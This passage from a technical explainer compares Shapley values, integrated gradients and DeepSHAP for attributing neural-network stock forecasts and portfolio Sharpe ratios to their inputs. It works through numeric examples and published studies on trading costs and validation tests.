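For the same stock and reference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT attributed 2.33 points to value and 0.17 to momentum. These figures differ from the Shapley values because the inputs interact. Value alone adds 2.0 points and momentum alone adds nothing, but together they add 2.5, so 0.5 points depend on having both. Shapley values split those 0.5 points equally, while the straight-line path from the reference to the stock's inputs gives 0.33 to value and 0.17 to momentum.

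The totals are close partly because larger differences in the two neurons offset each other:

| | Value, Shapley | Momentum, Shapley | Value, integrated gradients | Momentum, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5·h2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Forecast | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods give identical results when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input. They also agree on simple products such as V × M, but not on the maximum of two inputs, which ReLU networks can easily produce. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated observations from each of two known functions and judged the differences "not excessively big". They recommend Baseline Shapley mainly because it also works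 for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

The choice can still matter for a single stock. For the earlier forecast that equals the smaller of V and M, integrated gradients assigned the whole 1% to momentum. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the forecast stays at zero until both have switched. (For the same function with inputs of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their formula also gives 0.5 each.)

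Their next example favours integrated gradients. The output is the cube of the sum of two inputs, again 5 and 1, which gives a total of 216. Integrated gradients divides this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. The proportional split seems more natural if a network simply adds two value descriptors and then transforms the total.

### The cost of exact values, and two shortcuts

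Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a forecast for every subset of the inputs, or 2ⁿ forecasts for n inputs. Five factors require 32 forecasts, and sixteen descriptors require 65,536. The 80 inputs of the Deep Factor Model would require about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would take about 38 million years at a billion forecasts a second.

One solution is to switch groups of inputs together. García-García and colleagues describe Vector SHAP, which treats all the past values of a variable as one input. For the Deep Factor Model, this would combine the five dates of each descriptor and leave 16 inputs. But a group's attribution generally differs from the sum of its inputs' separate attributions. Suppose the forecast, in percent, is the product of momentum and two value descriptors, all of which are 1 for the stock and 0 for the reference. If the three inputs are switched separately, each gets a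 third of the 1% forecast, so value gets 0.67% in total. If the two value descriptors are switched together, value gets 0.5%. The analyst should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results.

Another solution is to sample random orders of the inputs. One order of 80 inputs takes 81 forecasts, so a thousand orders take 81,000. The forecast changes in each order add up to the full difference from the reference forecast, so completeness holds even with only a few orders.

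KernelSHAP samples subsets instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it along with the name SHAP. The analyst calculates the forecast for each sampled subset, then fits a linear regression in which each input is a 1 if it has switched and a 0 if it has not. The coefficients are the Shapley values, provided that a subset with s of the n inputs has the weight

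(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is largest for subsets with very few or nearly all of the inputs. It is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the coefficients to add up to the full difference.

In the example, the two remaining subsets have equal weight. The regression fits value's coefficient to 2.0 and momentum's to 0, with the constraint that the two add up to 2.5. Splitting the extra half point equally gives the smallest squared error, so the coefficients are again 2.25 and 0.25. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer forecasts than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

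DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's structure. It passes DeepLIFT's multipliers back through the network for each of many reference stocks and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee derive it as an approximation that assumes independent inputs and a linear network, and return-forecasting networks satisfy neither assumption.

As a result, numbers reported as "SHAP values" may not be the network's Shapley values. With (0, 0) as the only reference, DeepSHAP gives the same result as DeepLIFT. With the three reference stocks used earlier, it attributes 1.56 to value and −0.06 to momentum, while the exact Shapley values are 1.50 and zero.

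The errors can be larger in deeper networks because DeepSHAP, like DeepLIFT, works layer by layer, so its results depend on how the network arranges its calculation, an objection raised by Sundararajan and Najmi. For networks A and B from the previous section, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 for value and −0.5 for momentum, but DeepSHAP gives 2.0 and −1.0 for network B. Adding references does not remove this error, whereas more sampling reduces the error in KernelSHAP. An analyst who needs DeepSHAP's speed could at least compare its values with those from sampled orders for a few stocks.

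### Breaking or respecting dependence among inputs

Both shortcuts usually fill in a missing input from reference stocks without considering the inputs that have already switched. Chen, Covert and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Conditional Shapley values instead fill in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and treated the marginal one as an approximation.

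The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but company descriptors are often highly correlated. Suppose earnings yield and book-to-market ratio are standardised, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. A model's forecast, in percent, equals the standardised earnings yield and does not depend on book-to-market. For a stock with a value of 1 on both, the forecast is 1%.

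| Known inputs | Marginal forecast | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Earnings yield | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Book-to-market | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Only the third row differs. Someone who knows that the book-to-market score is 1 would expect an earnings yield score of 0.8, and therefore a forecast of 0.8%. In the marginal version, earnings yield gets 1.0 and book-to-market gets zero. In the conditional version, book-to-market adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.4. Earnings yield adds 1.0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 0.6.

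Marginal Shapley values show which inputs the model used for a forecast. A risk manager who wants to know what would happen if the supplier's book-to-market figure were wrong needs marginal values. Here the forecast would not change, because the model does not use book-to-market. Conditional values measure how much knowing each input tells us about the forecast. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two depends on the application.

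They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, since replacing an input the model ignores cannot change its prediction.

The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues predicted the response with a lasso regression, which tends to pick one input from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The marginal ranking improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Changing the model can therefore provide some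 of the benefit of using conditional values.

Critics object that conditional Shapley values can give credit to an input the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a lasso that used three of ten medical measurements, and the conditional values for the other seven were non-zero. If a fund has promised to ignore a company's country, a non-zero attribution to country could look like a breach. Chen and colleagues think such an attribution can be useful because it can reveal that other inputs are acting as proxies for the excluded one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that this doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which applies to v and not to the model itself.

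The conditional version is also difficult to estimate. The obvious method is to average the forecasts of past stocks that match the known inputs, but an exact value, such as a company's earnings yield, may occur only once in the data. Any single input then identifies the stock, so the first input added gets the entire difference from the average forecast. Averaged over all orders, each of 16 descriptors gets one sixteenth of that difference, regardless of how the model uses them. Counting similar values as matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi find that the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

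Marginal values are also problematic because computing them involves evaluating the network on companies that could not exist. For example, the calculation can combine one company's positive ratio of net income to market value with another's negative return on equity, although both ratios have net income in the numerator. The network's forecast for such a company is an extrapolation, but it still counts in the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, the marginal and conditional values can differ by an arbitrary factor.

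High correlation can also make marginal values change when the model is retrained. If earnings yield and book-to-market are almost identical, the model from one training run may use only the first and the model from another only the second. The two models would give nearly the same forecasts for real companies, but the marginal attributions would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The conditional attributions would stay near (0.5, 0.5).

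*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of what causes what. Book-to-market would get 0.4 if it caused earnings yield, as in the conditional version, and zero if a common cause explained their correlation, as in the marginal version. Both ratios have the share price in the denominator, so a common cause explains at least part of the correlation. This version is difficult to apply because few pairs of descriptors have such an obvious causal structure.

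Marginal Shapley values seem the better default for explaining a forecast to a client, because the client is asking about the model. Grouping related descriptors removes some of the disagreement between the two versions. If earnings yield and book-to-market both belong to the value factor, that factor's total is 1.0 in both versions. The disagreement remains when factors are correlated with each other, as value and momentum are, because a fall in the share price lowers momentum and makes the stock cheaper.

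### Axioms from asset pricing

People who price bonds and options routinely ask how a price responds to an interest rate or to volatility, and whether the response grows or shrinks. In *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, Chen and Gao (2024) turn such patterns into axioms and prove which ones Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients satisfy.

| Axiom | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
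|---|---|---|
| If the price increases with an input, a value above the reference gets no negative attribution | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Raising such an input further never lowers its attribution (demand monotonicity) | Satisfies | Can fail |
| If the price responds less and less to an input, or more and more, so does the attribution per unit | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| If one asset is always more sensitive to an input than another, its attribution is at least as large | Satisfies | Satisfies |
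| The calculation stays within the range of the training data, if that range is convex | Can fail | Satisfies |

A zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity, shows how integrated gradients can fail. The bond's price is c·e^(−rT), where c is the payment, r the interest rate and T the number of years. If a 30-year bond pays $100, its price falls from $16.53 to $4.98 when the rate rises from 6% to 10%. With a reference in which the rate and the payment are both zero, Chen and Gao's formula for integrated gradients gives the rate an attribution of −$29.80 before the rise and −$26.70 after it. A client would see a smaller negative contribution from interest rates just after higher rates had cut the bond's value by 70%. With the same reference, the baseline Shapley attribution moves in the right direction, from −$41.70 to −$47.50.

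Baseline Shapley can fail in a crisis. On 1 August 2008 the S&P 500 was about 1270 and expected volatility was about 0.23. By 21 November the index had fallen to 756 and volatility had risen to 0.81. To explain the change in an option's price between these dates, Baseline Shapley uses the model's price for an index of 1270 with volatility of 0.81, and for an index of 756 with volatility of 0.23. The data contain nothing like either combination, because volatility tends to rise when share prices fall. Integrated gradients uses only points on the straight line between the two dates' values, and the data include some observations near that line.

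Chen and Gao report no attributions for these two dates, so the example shows a risk but not the size of the error. They trained networks on 123,969 option records from 2008, using the index level, interest rate, time to expiry, strike price and volatility. For an option on 5 February, when the market was fairly calm, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley gave similar explanations. When Chen and Gao varied the index between 1220 and 1320 for a put option, integrated gradients violated demand monotonicity but Baseline Shapley did not.

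The monotonicity axioms apply less often to return forecasts. Option theory implies that a call option gains value when the share price rises, but no theory requires a return forecast to rise with momentum, and in the small network the forecast sometimes falls as momentum rises. The axiom about the range of the data is more relevant. Integrated gradients satisfies it only if the range is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This may not hold for stocks, as the earlier example of the bank and the software company suggests.

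### From Shapley values to a simple formula

Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, use Shapley values to find a formula that can replace the network. Their network forecasts the next trade instead of the next month, using a stock's last 20 trades to predict the next return and signed volume. The return is the change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Signed volume is the size of a trade, positive if the buyer initiated it and negative if the seller did.

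The data cover ten US stocks in June 2024. Five are large-tick stocks, including Intel and Pfizer, whose buying and selling prices are usually one tick (the smallest permitted price step) apart. The other five, including Apple and Nvidia, are small-tick stocks, with wider gaps between the two prices. Naviglio and Lillo removed the first and last 30 minutes of each day and the most extreme observations, then trained on the first half of the sample and tested on the second.

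The network has 40 inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons with tanh activations, and two outputs, for a total of about 8,900 weights and biases. The benchmark vector autoregression predicts the same two outputs with linear equations in the same 40 inputs. The table gives the average out-of-sample R² in each group, including two versions of the formula described below.

| | Linear benchmark | Network | Formula, last trade only | Formula, 20 trades |
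|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, large-tick | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Returns, small-tick | 4.0% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Signed volume, large-tick | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Signed volume, small-tick | 9.7% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 13.2% |

The network forecast returns more accurately than the linear benchmark for nine of the ten stocks, and signed volume for seven. To find out what the network had learned, Naviglio and Lillo estimated Shapley values with DeepSHAP, because exact values would need about 1.1 trillion forecasts per observation.

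The most recent trade had by far the largest attributions. A purchase raised the forecasts of both the next return and the next signed volume, and a sale lowered them. This fits the known patterns that trades push prices in their own direction and that purchases tend to follow purchases. The effects levelled off for large trades.

On average, a price rise in the previous return lowered the forecast of the next one, which suggests a short-term reversal. But the previous return's attribution also depended on the direction of the last trade. If that trade had left the price unchanged, the attribution had the same sign as the trade, consistent with continued buying or selling pressure. If the price had moved, the attribution usually had the opposite sign. A linear model cannot represent this, because it gives a zero return the same contribution after a purchase as after a sale.

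Naviglio and Lillo then compared the network's forecasts with actual outcomes. They sorted observations by the last signed volume, split them according to whether the previous return was negative, zero or positive, and averaged the forecasts and outcomes in each group. They repeated this with the roles of return and volume reversed. The main patterns matched, although the network exaggerated some asymmetries, especially for large-tick stocks. The linear benchmark did not reproduce the sharp change between sales and purchases or the levelling off for large trades.

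This check supports the network's forecasts but not their division among the inputs. The raw averages show what usually follows a purchase that left the price unchanged, but not how much of the forecast is due to the purchase and how much to the unchanged price, so an incorrect division with the right total would also pass the check. The division is uncertain because the two inputs are dependent. Naviglio and Lillo estimate that the unexpected part of a trade's signed volume accounts, on average, for 16% to 18% of the variance in the unexpected part of the accompanying return. Conditional Shapley values could therefore have assigned more of the forecast to the previous return.

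The formula gives the evidence a firmer basis. For the next return it reads

rₜ = a + A·tanh(βvₜ₋₁) + sign(vₜ₋₁)·[C − B·tanh(λ|rₜ₋₁|)] + error

where v is signed volume, r is the return and the other letters are constants fitted to the training data. The first tanh term is the levelling effect of the last trade. The bracket is the part that depends on the previous return, and B is larger than C so that its sign can change. With C = 1, B = 2 and λ = 1, a purchase that left the price unchanged adds 1 to the forecast through this term. If the price moved by 2 units in either direction, the term subtracts 0.93. The equation for signed volume has the same form with different constants.

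The formula, which has six constants per equation and takes only the last trade as input, beat the linear benchmark for every stock on both outputs. It beat the network on returns for seven of the ten stocks, all but Intel, Apple and Tesla. The longer version applies the same shapes to 20 trades and gives older trades less weight. It did little to improve the return forecasts but beat the network on signed volume for all ten stocks.

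A large network could closely approximate this formula, so the network's lower accuracy probably reflects estimation error. The formula's success is better evidence for the pattern than the attributions alone, because out-of-sample returns could have contradicted it. However, Naviglio and Lillo averaged the Shapley values over all observations for each stock, apparently including the test half, so the test data may have influenced their choice of formula. The effect is probably small because the formula has so few constants.

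It is also unclear how much the Shapley values contributed, since the raw averages already showed the levelling off and the dependence on the previous return. Naviglio and Lillo did not compare their formula with one designed from those averages alone. This comparison would be harder for monthly forecasts, which have a far weaker signal and often many more inputs. Raw averages would be much noisier, so an analyst would have to rely more on the network when choosing which patterns to test.

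## Moving from single forecasts to portfolios and their performance

The methods described so far attribute the forecast for one stock to the model's inputs. A manager who holds hundreds of stocks needs a summary of these attributions, and most clients care more about what the portfolio earned than about the forecasts.

### From single stocks to a long-short portfolio

To find how much the value factor contributes to a long-short portfolio's forecast, an analyst adds up each stock's attributions for the value descriptors, weights these totals by the holdings on each side, and subtracts the short side from the long side. The attributions in this example are in percentage points.

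| Stock | Holding | Earnings yield | Book-to-market | Value factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of the long side | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| B | 40% of the long side | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 50% of the short side | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| D | 50% of the short side | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Value contributes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points to the long side's forecast and 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.2 points to the short side's. Subtracting the second from the first shows that value accounts for 0.6 points of the gap between the two forecasts. The factor shares in the Deep Factor Model do not include this subtraction, because they cover only the stocks the portfolio would buy.

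If all the attributions use the same reference, the reference forecast cancels when the short side's attributions are subtracted from the long side's. The total then equals the gap between the two sides' forecasts for any reference, but the choice of reference can still change how that gap is divided among the inputs. In the small network, the forecast is ReLU(V + M − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(V − M). Suppose a portfolio buys the stock with V = 2 and M = 1 and shorts the one with V = −1 and M = 0, so the gap is 2.5 points. With the average stock as the reference, integrated gradients attributes 1/6 of a point to momentum for the first stock and nothing for the second, so momentum contributes +1/6 of a point to the gap. With a reference of V = 0 and M = 2, the attributions to momentum are −5/6 and −2/3, so momentum contributes −1/6 of a point.

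Average attributions over many stocks can be signed or absolute. If the value factor's attribution is +0.4 for one stock and −0.4 for another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.4. The signed average explains the forecast of a portfolio that holds equal amounts of both stocks, where value has no net effect. The absolute average measures how strongly the network uses value across stocks, but it has no direction and doesn't add up to any forecast. If the portfolio instead buys the first stock and sells the second short, value contributes 0.8 points to the difference between their forecasts, which a report showing only the signed average would hide.

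Average absolute attributions depend on whether the analyst sums the descriptors or takes absolute values first. Stock B's descriptors for the value factor have attributions of +0.2 and −0.1. The factor's absolute attribution is 0.1 if the analyst sums first, and 0.3 if the analyst takes absolute values first. Summing first seems better for a report on factors, since the client wants to know about the value factor as a whole.

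### Inputs that shape forecasts without improving them

Suppose two stocks return +1% and −1%. Value contributes +0.4 and −0.4 points to their forecasts, and momentum contributes −0.3 and +0.3, so the forecasts are +0.1% and −0.1%. Measured by average absolute contribution, momentum is almost as important as value. But momentum makes the forecasts less accurate. The squared error for each stock is 0.81 with momentum and 0.36 without it, so removing momentum would raise the R² from 19% to 64%. Both R² figures are far higher than is possible with real returns.

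Gu, Kelly and Xiu's 2020 study set the standard for measuring an input's importance by its effect on a model's accuracy. They replace one input at a time with zero for every stock and month, leave the fitted model unchanged, and measure the input's importance as the drop in R². Zero represents the median stock because they scale each characteristic's ranks to run from −1 to 1. They average the drops over the training samples and rescale them to add up to 1 for each model.

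Their main result was that very different models relied on much the same inputs. The most important were recent price trends, such as momentum and short-term reversal, along with measures of liquidity and volatility. The long-short portfolio from their four-layer network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. According to Systematically Biased's newsletter article *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, they attributed the advantage of networks and trees to nonlinear interactions that other methods miss.

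Calculating the loss on training data shows which inputs the model relied on to fit past returns, but an input can appear important because it fits noise. Neutralising one input at a time also counts interactions more than once. For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, setting value to zero lowers the forecast by 2.5 points and setting momentum to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the two effects add up to 3.0 points, more than the forecast itself. Losses of R² have the same problem, and rescaling them to add up to 1 hides the double counting without removing it.

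### Dividing portfolio performance among predictors

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues avoid both problems by applying Shapley values to out-of-sample performance. The calculation for the Sharpe ratio runs as follows:

1. Put the groups of predictors in a random order and add them one at a time.
2. At each step, forecast every stock's return using its actual values for the groups already added. For the other groups, average the forecast over values from the training data.
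3. Form the portfolio from these forecasts each month and record its actual return.
4. Calculate the Sharpe ratio over the whole period. The change when a group joins is its contribution in that order.

They average the contributions over 100 orders, 50 random ones and their reversals. The averages add up to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio minus that of a baseline portfolio, which an investor without any predictors would hold. The same procedure works for any model and any performance measure. Unlike forecast attribution, it accounts for how the manager turns forecasts into positions. An input that raised every forecast by the same amount could have a large forecast attribution but would not change the ranking, so it would contribute nothing to performance.

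The application uses boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, instead of a neural network. It has 207 company characteristics in 20 groups, and the test runs from 1973 to 2021. The model predicts which fifth of the market each stock's return will fall into. The portfolio buys the stocks in the predicted top fifth and sells short those in the bottom fifth, leaving out the smallest companies and weighting the rest by market value. With the market as the baseline, the main contributions are:

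| | Annual mean return, % | Annual volatility, % | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the market | 7.44 | 15.86 | 0.47 |
| Risk | +4.82 | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Earnings | +2.50 | −0.29 | +0.20 |
| Seasonal momentum | +1.58 | −0.85 | +0.16 |
| Momentum | +4.50 | +2.34 | +0.15 |
| Valuation ratio | +0.28 | −1.24 | +0.09 |
| The other 15 groups | +1.46 | −3.13 | +0.38 |
| Portfolio | 22.58 | 12.53 | 1.80 |

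The Risk group contains measures such as beta and volatility. Half of the ten seasonal momentum measures use a stock's returns in the same calendar month of earlier years, and the other half use its past returns without that seasonal part. The first four groups account for 65% of the increase in the Sharpe ratio. Momentum adds almost as much return as Risk but less than half as much to the Sharpe ratio, because it also makes the portfolio more volatile. Valuation ratios add hardly any return and help mainly by lowering volatility, an effect that an attribution of return forecasts could not show.

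The method can also separate the long and short sides of the portfolio. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this for alpha, the part of the return that exposure to common factors does not explain. Alpha measured against six factors is 19.45% a year, and the two sides contribute about equally. Risk's contribution comes mostly from the short side.

The choice of baseline affects the attribution of a portfolio's return much as the choice of reference affects the attribution of a forecast. If the baseline were cash instead of the market, the groups' contributions would sum to the full 22.58 points of mean return instead of 15.14. The market is a natural baseline for an investor who would otherwise hold an index fund, but less so for a client of a market-neutral fund.

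The results also depend on how the researchers train the model. When the trees forecast the return itself instead of the fifth, the same 207 characteristics give a Sharpe ratio of only 0.71. The contributions in the table therefore describe one way of using these characteristics, not the general worth of each group.

Performance fell sharply after 2002. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 2.38 up to then and 0.95 afterwards, while the market's rose from 0.30 to 0.77. Risk's contribution fell from 0.60 to 0.04, and Momentum's from 0.27 to −0.08. In the later period, the contributions of all 20 groups add up to just 0.18. This is less than the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio over 19 years, about 0.23, so the signs of the smaller contributions mean little.

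Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that investors may have learned about the patterns from academic studies. The choice of inputs may also have made the earlier results look better. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point out that many machine-learning studies use published anomalies as predictors and overlook how the strategies would have performed in real time. An investor in 1973 could not have known which characteristics researchers would later publish. A contribution calculated on a backtest can therefore reflect hindsight, even if every forecast uses only earlier data.

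### Shapley values or switching groups off?

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also calculated contributions to alpha by setting one group at a time to zero, as Gu, Kelly and Xiu do for R². These contributions added up to 27.68%, although the actual alpha was 19.45%. Risk's contribution was 7.94 points, compared with 4.34 using Shapley values, and the contributions of five groups changed sign.

In slides for a February 2026 talk, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared Shapley values with a method that shuffles a group's values across companies. The contributions measured by shuffling added up to 36.20%, while the alpha in the updated results was 19.44%. Shuffling probably overstates the total more because it replaces a stock's scores with another company's instead of neutral ones, which adds noise to the ranking as well as removing information.

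The Shapley calculation in the original study needed about 176 trillion evaluations of the fitted models, which took 580 core-months of computing. By the time of the talk, a monthly update took about seven minutes. The slides describe a plan to use the contributions in real time by neutralising groups that have recently hurt performance, but give no results for it.

### Following an input through to trading costs

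These performance figures exclude trading costs. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* that return forecasts that ignore these costs rely too heavily on short-lived characteristics and lead to poor net returns. An input that improves a portfolio's performance before costs can therefore worsen it once costs are included.

Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, trace this effect step by step. They trade 346 large US stocks daily from 2006 to 2024. They remove the part of each stock's return that five common factors explain, and bet that the remainder will revert to its usual level. A network with 18 inputs and four hidden layers sets the size of each position without first forecasting returns. They train it to maximise the Sharpe ratio after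 costs of 0.05% of the value traded, and do the same with boosted trees.

Their attribution is a slope. They multiply input i by a coefficient λᵢ, which is normally 1, and define the input's attribution for any portfolio measure Q as

φᵢ(Q) = ∂Q/∂λᵢ, at λ = 1

If an input has an attribution of 0.2 for the Sharpe ratio, making it 10% stronger would raise the ratio by about 0.02. The chain rule carries the attribution from one measure to the next:

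1. **Weights.** DeepSHAP gives each input's contribution to each position in the network, and a similar method does so for the trees. The researchers then allow for the rescaling that makes the absolute weights add up to 1.
2. **Turnover.** This is the sum of the absolute changes in weights from one day to the next. An input adds to turnover if its contribution changes in the same direction as the trades.
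3. **Return.** Multiplying an input's contributions to the weights by the stocks' actual returns gives its contribution to the gross return. Subtracting its share of the trading costs gives the net figure.
4. **Volatility.** An input raises volatility if its contribution to return tends to be high on days when the portfolio's return is high.
5. **Sharpe ratio.** With mean return μ and volatility σ, the attribution is φ(μ)/σ − μ·φ(σ)/σ².

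Suppose a portfolio has a mean return of 6% a year before costs and 3% after them, with a volatility of 5%. One input has an attribution of 1.0 percentage point for the gross return and 0.2 points for volatility. Its attribution for the gross Sharpe ratio is 1.0/5 − 6 × 0.2/25 = 0.15. If the input also adds 9.5 percentage points to daily turnover, trading costs rise by 1.2 points a year, and the input's attribution for the net return is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 points. Its attribution for the net Sharpe ratio is then −0.2/5 − 3 × 0.2/25 = −0.06.

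Liang and colleagues find that 13 of their network's 18 inputs contribute positively to the gross Sharpe ratio, but only six to the net one. The latest residual return and its predicted next value help before costs but are the two most harmful inputs after costs. Averaging their absolute contributions to the portfolio weights would not have revealed this, because both have only a modest effect on position sizes.

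These attributions are not shares of the Sharpe ratio. Liang and colleagues also test a linear model, for which the attributions must add up to zero because strengthening every input by 10% makes every position 10% larger, and the rescaling then undoes this. The first step is also an approximation, because DeepSHAP doesn't measure a slope at a point. For value in the small network, the slope with respect to λ is 3.0, while DeepSHAP gives 2.33 with the average stock as the reference.

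To check the approximation, Liang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio directly, using more than 500 sampled sets of inputs. Over all inputs and years, these values had a correlation with their attributions of about 0.90 for the network and 0.76 for the trees. The correlation for the trees is not especially high, since the attributions explain about 58% of the variance in the Shapley values. The method may suit trees less well because their output changes in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

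Most of the attributions for a single year are too noisy to interpret. Between 7.0% and 10.1% of them were significant at the 5% level, depending on the model and on whether the Sharpe ratio was gross or net, while chance alone would give about 5%. For the network's net Sharpe ratio, 33 of 342 were significant and chance would produce about 17, so roughly half of the 33 could be false alarms. The tests also don't account for the uncertainty from training the model.

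### Better explanation or less trading?

Liang and colleagues then use the attributions to change the portfolio without retraining the model. Before each trading year, they calculate each input's attribution for the previous year's net Sharpe ratio and multiply the input by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 based on that attribution. In their "stabilised" version, the multipliers compound from year to year, with the cumulative multiplier kept between 0 and 3. An input that gets a multiplier of 0.6 three years in a row falls to 22% of its original strength.

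| Model and adjustment | Gross Sharpe ratio | Net Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, none | 1.305 | 0.575 | 26.7% |
| Network, latest year only | 1.288 | 0.685 | 22.0% |
| Network, stabilised | 1.153 | 0.825 | 13.0% |
| Trees, none | 1.021 | 0.618 | 13.2% |
| Trees, stabilised | 1.068 | 0.664 | 14.3% |
| Trees, stabilised and averaged with the network's | 1.168 | 0.756 | 14.1% |

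The adjustment raises the network's net Sharpe ratio by 0.25 because it reduces turnover from 26.7% to 13.0%. At a trading cost of 0.05% of the value traded, annual costs fall from about 3.4% to 1.6%. The adjustment lowers the gross Sharpe ratio by 0.15, but the saving in costs more than offsets this by narrowing the gap between the gross and net ratios by 0.40.

The attributions show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues compared the network's attributions for each year with those of the year before. The median correlation was 0.995 for turnover but only 0.07 for the gross Sharpe ratio. Past attributions therefore very reliably identified which inputs would cause trading, but hardly helped predict which would earn money before costs.

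A manager can also reduce turnover without explaining the forecasts, for example by moving only halfway to the new weights each day or by skipping small trades. Liang and colleagues show that their adjustment still helps when they scale positions by volatility, but they do not compare it with a simple rule like these. A rule that cut turnover to 13.0% and left volatility unchanged would match the net Sharpe ratio of 0.825 if it gave up no more than about 0.6 of the 6.0 points of annual gross return. The attributions may well do better by weakening only the inputs whose trades don't pay, but a direct comparison is needed to show this.

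The results for the trees are better evidence that the attributions contain useful information about returns. The trees' turnover rises slightly, so the 0.14 improvement in their net Sharpe ratio comes entirely from better performance before costs. This improvement is significant at the 5% level, but the adjustment that produces it also draws on the network's attributions. With the trees' own stabilised attributions alone, the improvement is 0.05 and not significant.

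Sharing attributions between models helped the trees but hurt the linear model. The linear model's own attributions from the latest year raise its net Sharpe ratio from almost zero to 0.21, again mostly through better gross performance. Averaging them with those of the network and the trees reduces the gain to between 0.06 and 0.09, which is not significant. A manager could not have known in advance whether sharing would help or hurt a given model.

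## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

Liang and colleagues checked their portfolio attributions against Shapley values. Agreement between two methods is reassuring, but both could be wrong about the model. A validator, who checks a model independently before a firm relies on it, needs to know whether the attributions are faithful, meaning that they match what the network does when its inputs change.

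A validator can start with the easiest test, adding up the attributions, and then move on to replacing inputs, randomising the network and simulating data. Most of the evidence on these tests comes from outside finance, mainly from image recognition, retail sales and weather. None of the studies below tests attributions of monthly stock return forecasts.

### Adding up the attributions

The validator adds up each stock's attributions and compares the total with the forecast, or with the difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. The basic LRP rule also assigns relevance to the biases, so a gap is harmless if the report shows that relevance on its own line. Any other gap points to a mistake, such as attributing the output of one network when the published forecast is the average of ten networks.

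Passing this test proves little, since a formula that ignored the network and gave each input an equal share would also pass.

### Replacing inputs

The next test takes the inputs with the largest attributions, sets them to neutral values, and measures how much the forecast changes. In the small network, the forecast is ReLU(V + M − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(V − M), and the neutral value for both scores is zero.

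| Inputs set to zero | Forecast | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | |
| Value | 0.0% | 2.5 |
| Momentum | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.0% | 2.5 |

Value matters more than momentum, consistent with the attributions from integrated gradients (2.33 and 0.17) and Shapley values (2.25 and 0.25). The separate drops add up to 3.0, while each pair of attributions adds up to 2.5, because both drops include the 0.5 points that depend on having value and momentum together.

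The drops can also add up to less than the forecast. In the earlier example, either of two value measures was enough to produce the full forecast of 1%, so replacing one at a time changes nothing. Attributions that must add up to the forecast should therefore not be expected to match the separate drops.

A better version, called a deletion test, replaces inputs cumulatively, starting with the largest attribution, and compares the result with replacement in random order. Here, replacing value first moves the forecast by 2.5 points, while replacing a random input first moves it by 1.5 on average. An insertion test starts from the neutral input and restores the stock's actual inputs one at a time. Restoring value first recovers 2.0 points, while restoring a random input first recovers 1.0 on average. The attributions fail a test if their order does no better than a random one.

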